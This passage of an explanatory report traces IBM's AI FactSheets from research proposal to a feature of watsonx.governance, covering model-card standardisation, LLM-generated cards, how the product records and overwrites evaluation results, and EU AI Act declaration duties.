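Richards and colleagues concluded that "one size does not fit all" for FactSheets. They return to the service for reporting damage and suppose that a city's ethics board must approve it. The board would care less about the model's structure than about personal data, since a photo might be traced to the phone's owner. It would also ask whether damage is harder to detect on crowded streets, so that wealthier neighborhoods get more repairs. The ten-question template for the catalog has no question about privacy, so the board would need a different FactSheet.

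The healthcare readers' requests support this view. But three of the six data scientists in the 2019 interviews wanted to compare models, and comparison is harder when every organization writes its own questions. Tailoring also weakens the original case for FactSheets, which depended on customers' ability to compare suppliers, and it lets a supplier that writes its own template choose the questions as well as the tests.

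Model cards vary widely because nobody enforces a common format. Mamirov and colleagues found 52 different headings for evaluation and 38 for training.

Piorkowski and colleagues expected organizations to settle on a "base plus extensions", in which every FactSheet covers the same core questions and each field or company adds its own. Mamirov and colleagues similarly propose that developers of all high-impact models report a core of 20 to 30 facts, including the exact names of the main tests. A shared core seems the best compromise available, but it would work only if it included the awkward questions, such as those on bias and known risks, and if suppliers ran the same tests.

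### Can software do the writing?

Software can already help make documents comparable. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) used a large language model (LLM) to rearrange 48 existing model cards into one standard template. The median card lost only 4.5% of its original pieces of information. About 10% of the sections needed corrections because the LLM had added or misread something. A company could therefore write for its own readers and use software to produce a standard version for everyone else, though the software cannot supply results for tests that nobody ran.

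Toma and colleagues also had an LLM write new cards for the same 48 models from the models' papers and technical files. A panel of other LLMs judged 26 cards entirely correct, and most of the rest had a single faulty section. Most errors were mismatches with the cited files, such as a wrong dataset size, and about a quarter were guesses. The generated text differed most from the human-written cards in sections that call for judgment, such as recommendations and the reasons for choosing particular data.

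These models were unusually well documented because the researchers had picked popular ones whose existing cards ran to at least 1,000 words. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that a third had no card and that the median card was about 238 words long. Rao and colleagues found that only 14% of 450,000 cards mentioned risks, and that 96% of those had copied the text from other cards.

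Better LLMs will make fewer mistakes, but they can't report what developers never wrote down. Toma and colleagues withheld different kinds of files and found that the cards were worst without the research paper. Even with every file, the LLM left the training datasets blank for 17 of the 48 models, compared with three in the human-written cards. The 1,000-row table in IBM's first study posed the same problem. Hind and colleagues had recommended collecting such facts while developers work, through a shared system that could receive them from many tools.

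## How did FactSheets become part of watsonx.governance, and what changed?

IBM turned its researchers' idea into software that records facts about AI while people build, test and use it. Each record, called a factsheet, covers one model, prompt template or deployment. The software helps developers who forget what they did. The researchers had wanted suppliers to publish FactSheets for customers, but companies use the software mainly to document AI for their own staff.

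### From Watson Studio to watsonx.governance

On 9 December 2020, IBM executive Dobrin (2020) announced that automated FactSheets would arrive during 2021 in Watson Studio, IBM's software for building models. Each customer would decide which facts to collect, the software would collect them throughout a model's life, and the FactSheet would come in different formats for colleagues and "external audiences". IBM (2021) repeated the plan in April 2021.

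IBM released the cloud version within a different product, Watson Knowledge Catalog, which companies use to keep track of their data. *Introducing AI Factsheets on Cloud Pak for Data as a Service* (Sabhlok, 2022) announced the release on 23 January 2022. Customers who ran IBM's software themselves could install AI Factsheets as an optional part of the same catalog in version 4.5 of Cloud Pak for Data, IBM's data and AI platform. AI Factsheets became a separate service in version 4.6, according to IBM's release notes, and that version was available by March 2023.

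IBM (2023) announced watsonx.governance on 14 November 2023, and it went on general sale on 5 December, according to ITPro's *IBM's watsonx.governance promises to build trust in generative AI*. The product combines AI Factsheets with two other IBM programs: Watson OpenScale, which monitors models, and OpenPages, which manages risk and compliance. IBM added it to Cloud Pak for Data with version 4.8.3 in February 2024.

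From then on, customers could install AI Factsheets within watsonx.governance or separately. The separate service covered only machine learning models, while watsonx.governance also covered generative AI, according to IBM's *AI Factsheets for Cloud Pak for Data*. This choice lasted less than two years, because IBM ended support for stand-alone use with version 5.3.0, according to its *AI Factsheets*. IBM's *What's new and changed in Common core services* dates that version to December 2025. Customers who use the stand-alone service must move to watsonx.governance, although IBM's product page still describes that option below the notice that support has ended.

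### Following one case through the software

IBM offers new users a sample project about car insurance claims. It contains three prompt templates, which are reusable instructions to a large language model with blanks for the details of each claim. One summarizes a claim, another extracts facts such as the car's make and model, and the last generates suggestions for the insurance agent. An insurer would document them like this:

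1. A business user creates an AI use case, which is a record of a problem and a request for an AI solution. The software stores it in an inventory, the company's collection of such records. The company may ask for approval at this point, by email or with a formal document.
2. The owner of the use case marks it "Awaiting development" and sends a link to a developer.
3. The developer writes a prompt template and attaches it to an "approach", meaning one way of solving the problem. The use case can contain several approaches, each with its own version number.
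4. The software starts a factsheet for the template. It records the prompt's wording, variables and settings, and which language model it uses.
5. A validator tests the prompt on sample claims, and the software adds the results. It adds more facts when the insurer puts the prompt into use and monitors it.
6. Validators and other colleagues review the use case, and can export a report for their files or for a regulator.

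According to IBM's documentation, the factsheet for a machine learning model also includes the source of the training data, measures of quality and fairness, drift in the data, and how many requests the model handles and how fast. These details answer many of the questions in the 2019 FactSheet, and people don't have to enter most of them by hand.

People still have to write the description of the use case, update its status and upload supporting documents. IBM's instructions for an earlier version list the model's purpose among the details users "can specify" after creating the use case, so users could apparently leave it blank. Software can't work out why a company wants a model or whom it might harm, and these were among the questions developers answered badly in IBM's studies.

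Automatic recording also covers only models and prompts "that you explicitly track", in IBM's words, and only from the moment tracking begins. It would have only partly helped the data scientist who spent hours reconstructing why a table had shrunk from 25 columns to 12. Sabhlok explains that AI Factsheets captures a model's input schema, the list of data fields the model expects. This would have shown the 12 remaining columns, but not why the other 13 were dropped.

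### Other companies' models, and AI agents

A company can also track models that it built with other tools. An administrator first turns on tracking for external models, as IBM's *Setting up AI governance* describes. A developer can then add the model to an inventory with a few lines of code and attach it to a use case. According to IBM, the factsheet also stores the name that an outside system, such as Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, uses for the model. watsonx.governance can add a model automatically when someone evaluates it there.

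This reveals little about how another company made its model. For a prompt template, the standard factsheet gives the language model's name and provider, but it has no category for the model's training data or safety tests. Arnold and colleagues had wanted the provider's own FactSheet included. An insurer could instead attach the provider's model card as a file, if there is one. In December 2024, IBM (2024) announced a closer link with SageMaker, Amazon's software for building models, to make it easier to share the model cards that customers keep there.

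IBM has since added records on AI agents, mostly outside the factsheets. IBM's *Governed agentic catalog* (2025) describes a store where companies can register agents and the agents' tools, and compare the test results of two agents. An entry can include the agent's source code and the outside services it depends on, according to IBM's technical reference.

In April 2026, *Securing AI Risk* (Sosa, 2026) announced a standard risk assessment for new agents. Before deployment, the company examines an agent's training data, inputs and output behavior and documents any risks. According to IBM's release notes, version 2.4.0 of watsonx.governance added a separate record type for tools and a library for agents. This version was part of the platform release that IBM (2026) announced in June.

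IBM's *Tracking assets in an AI use case* does not, however, list agents among the things a company can track in a use case. It lists prompt templates, machine learning models, Python functions and external models. If the insurer replaced its three prompts with one agent that handled the whole claim, the main facts about that agent would probably be in the catalog and the risk assessment, not in a factsheet.

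### From public declaration to internal record

The product differs from the researchers' proposal on all four of these points:

| | FactSheet (2018–2019 proposal) | Factsheet (watsonx.governance) |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | The supplier of an AI service | The software and the staff of the company using it |
| Who reads it? | Customers choosing a service | Colleagues with access, and anyone they send a report to |
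| Is it public? | Yes, if the supplier decides to publish one | No, unless the company publishes a report |
| Can results be altered? | No, under the 2019 rules | Yes, a new evaluation overwrites the last one |

IBM illustrates the product with a fictional company, Golden Bank, that wants a model to help it sell investment products. The bank's business analysts request the model, its data scientists build it, its engineers deploy it, and they all follow its progress in the factsheet. Golden Bank reads only what its own employees and software have recorded, not a supplier's FactSheet.

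Access to an inventory is also limited to colleagues whom its owner adds as administrators, editors or viewers, according to IBM. The software doesn't depend on the kind of disclosure that the researchers had in mind, but a company can still export a report and give it to customers.

IBM's marketing does not reflect this change. Its 2023 announcement called watsonx.governance a "nutrition label" for AI, but food companies print nutrition labels on the package, where shoppers can read them. Dobrin used the same comparison in 2020, and told BigDATAwire in March 2021 that the product aimed to build trust among the consumers a model affects. Yet BigDATAwire's *A Nutrition Label for AI* also reports that Dobrin thought the documents would suit data scientists, regulators and experienced analysts but be slightly too difficult for ordinary business users, which suggests that most consumers would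 have struggled with them too.

The most troubling difference is that, according to IBM's documentation, if a company evaluates a prompt before launch and again in production, the second set of results replaces the first. Suppose the insurer's validator finds that the summarizing prompt often leaves out injuries, but the insurer launches it anyway and a later test on simpler claims goes well. The factsheet would then show only the good result.

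IBM calls this "a complete record of the current state of the asset". That suits someone monitoring a live system, but an auditor investigating a mishandled claim needs to know what the insurer knew at launch. The insurer could preserve the earlier result by exporting a report before the second test, but someone would have to remember to do it. The 2019 rules would have preserved the result without that step.

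### Who has used them?

It is unclear whether any supplier, including IBM, ever published a FactSheet for a service it sold. IBM's best-known examples describe free or illustrative models. Besides the Object Detector, they include a program that classifies sounds and a model that predicts mortgage approvals. OECD's *Use cases using the IBM Factsheets* (2023) reports that the sound classifier's FactSheet took about a week, including interviews with the model's builders and several rounds of revision. For the mortgage model's FactSheet, IBM used both interviews and software that recorded the data scientist's work.

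IBM Research collected its work on FactSheets on a website called AI FactSheets 360. In November 2023, an outside directory, Responsible AI Toolkit, listed the site as a research effort to promote transparency (*IBM AI AI FactSheets 360*, 2023). It is unclear whether IBM still maintains the site.

There is little independent evidence about the commercial product either. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, lists it in a catalog of tools for trustworthy AI but does not vet the tools. The OECD invites users to describe their experience, but the only case in its entry, *IBM Factsheets for AI Governance*, is about IBM's own examples.

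IBM's *AI governance software and solutions* names Banco do Brasil, a large Brazilian bank, as a customer that has built governance into its AI. *Governed Agentic Catalog Controls for Admin‑Enabled, Multi‑Tenant Tool and Agent Management* (2026), a request on IBM's feedback site, IBM Ideas, asks on behalf of the accounting firm EY for tighter controls on agents. It suggests that EY uses watsonx.governance or was considering it, but it was posted from a guest account. Neither source shows whether factsheets led anyone to make better decisions.

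In June 2026, the research firm Gartner named IBM a Leader in its first ranking of AI governance platforms, which covers much more than factsheets. Ashoori and Byrd (2026) wrote in their promotional announcement, *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™*, that governance can no longer rely on "isolated checkpoints or documentation alone". This view is sensible, though it contrasts with the product's origins as a documentation project.

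IBM's claims about the benefits are plausible but mostly untested. Sabhlok said that automatic recording would save data scientists time. In a survey that IBM commissioned, 68% of AI professionals at larger companies said their teams spent a medium or large amount of time on documentation, so there was time to save. Dobrin also reported that 84% of AI professionals thought consumers were more likely to choose a company open about its AI. This is weak evidence for the researchers' argument that companies benefit from disclosure, because it measures what AI professionals believe about consumers rather than what consumers do.

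### The law requires a declaration

Arnold and colleagues expected competition to turn voluntary FactSheets into a practical requirement, but the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires by law a declaration of conformity for every high-risk AI system. The EU already accepted supplier's declarations for radio equipment and some medical devices, so it did not need IBM's proposal to arrive at the idea.

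Under the Act, the duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider must sign a statement that the system meets the Act's requirements, take responsibility for it, and keep the statement for ten years. This is a true supplier's declaration because there is a set of requirements to conform to, and IBM's researchers had no such set in 2018. A provider that neglects its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

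The provider must also prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market, covering the system's purpose, design, training data, tests, known risks and any later changes. A factsheet could supply much of this, but the AI Act requires test logs and dated, signed test reports. A company that relied on factsheets would therefore have to save each evaluation before the next one replaced it. CIO Dive reports that IBM's customers can use watsonx.governance with a security product to check their compliance with a dozen sets of rules, including the AI Act.

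Self-assessment is enough for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, grading exams and judging creditworthiness. The supplier of the loan service in IBM's original argument could therefore assess its own service. Providers of biometric systems on the list, such as those that identify people from a distance, can assess their own systems only if they have fully applied official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise an independent body must do the assessment. AI inside products such as medical devices follows the existing rules for those products, which often require an independent body too.

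Many AI services need no declaration. The list exempts biometric systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as the fingerprint lock. It covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not car insurance, so the prompts in IBM's sample project would probably fall outside it too.

As passed in 2024, the Act requires providers of most listed systems to put a copy of the declaration in a public EU database. Providers give the technical documentation only to authorities that ask for it. Business customers receive instructions for use, which are closer to a FactSheet than the declaration is. The instructions must give the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people.

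None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The European Commission had proposed the delay largely because the technical standards were not ready, the same obstacle that Hind and colleagues had pointed to in 2018.
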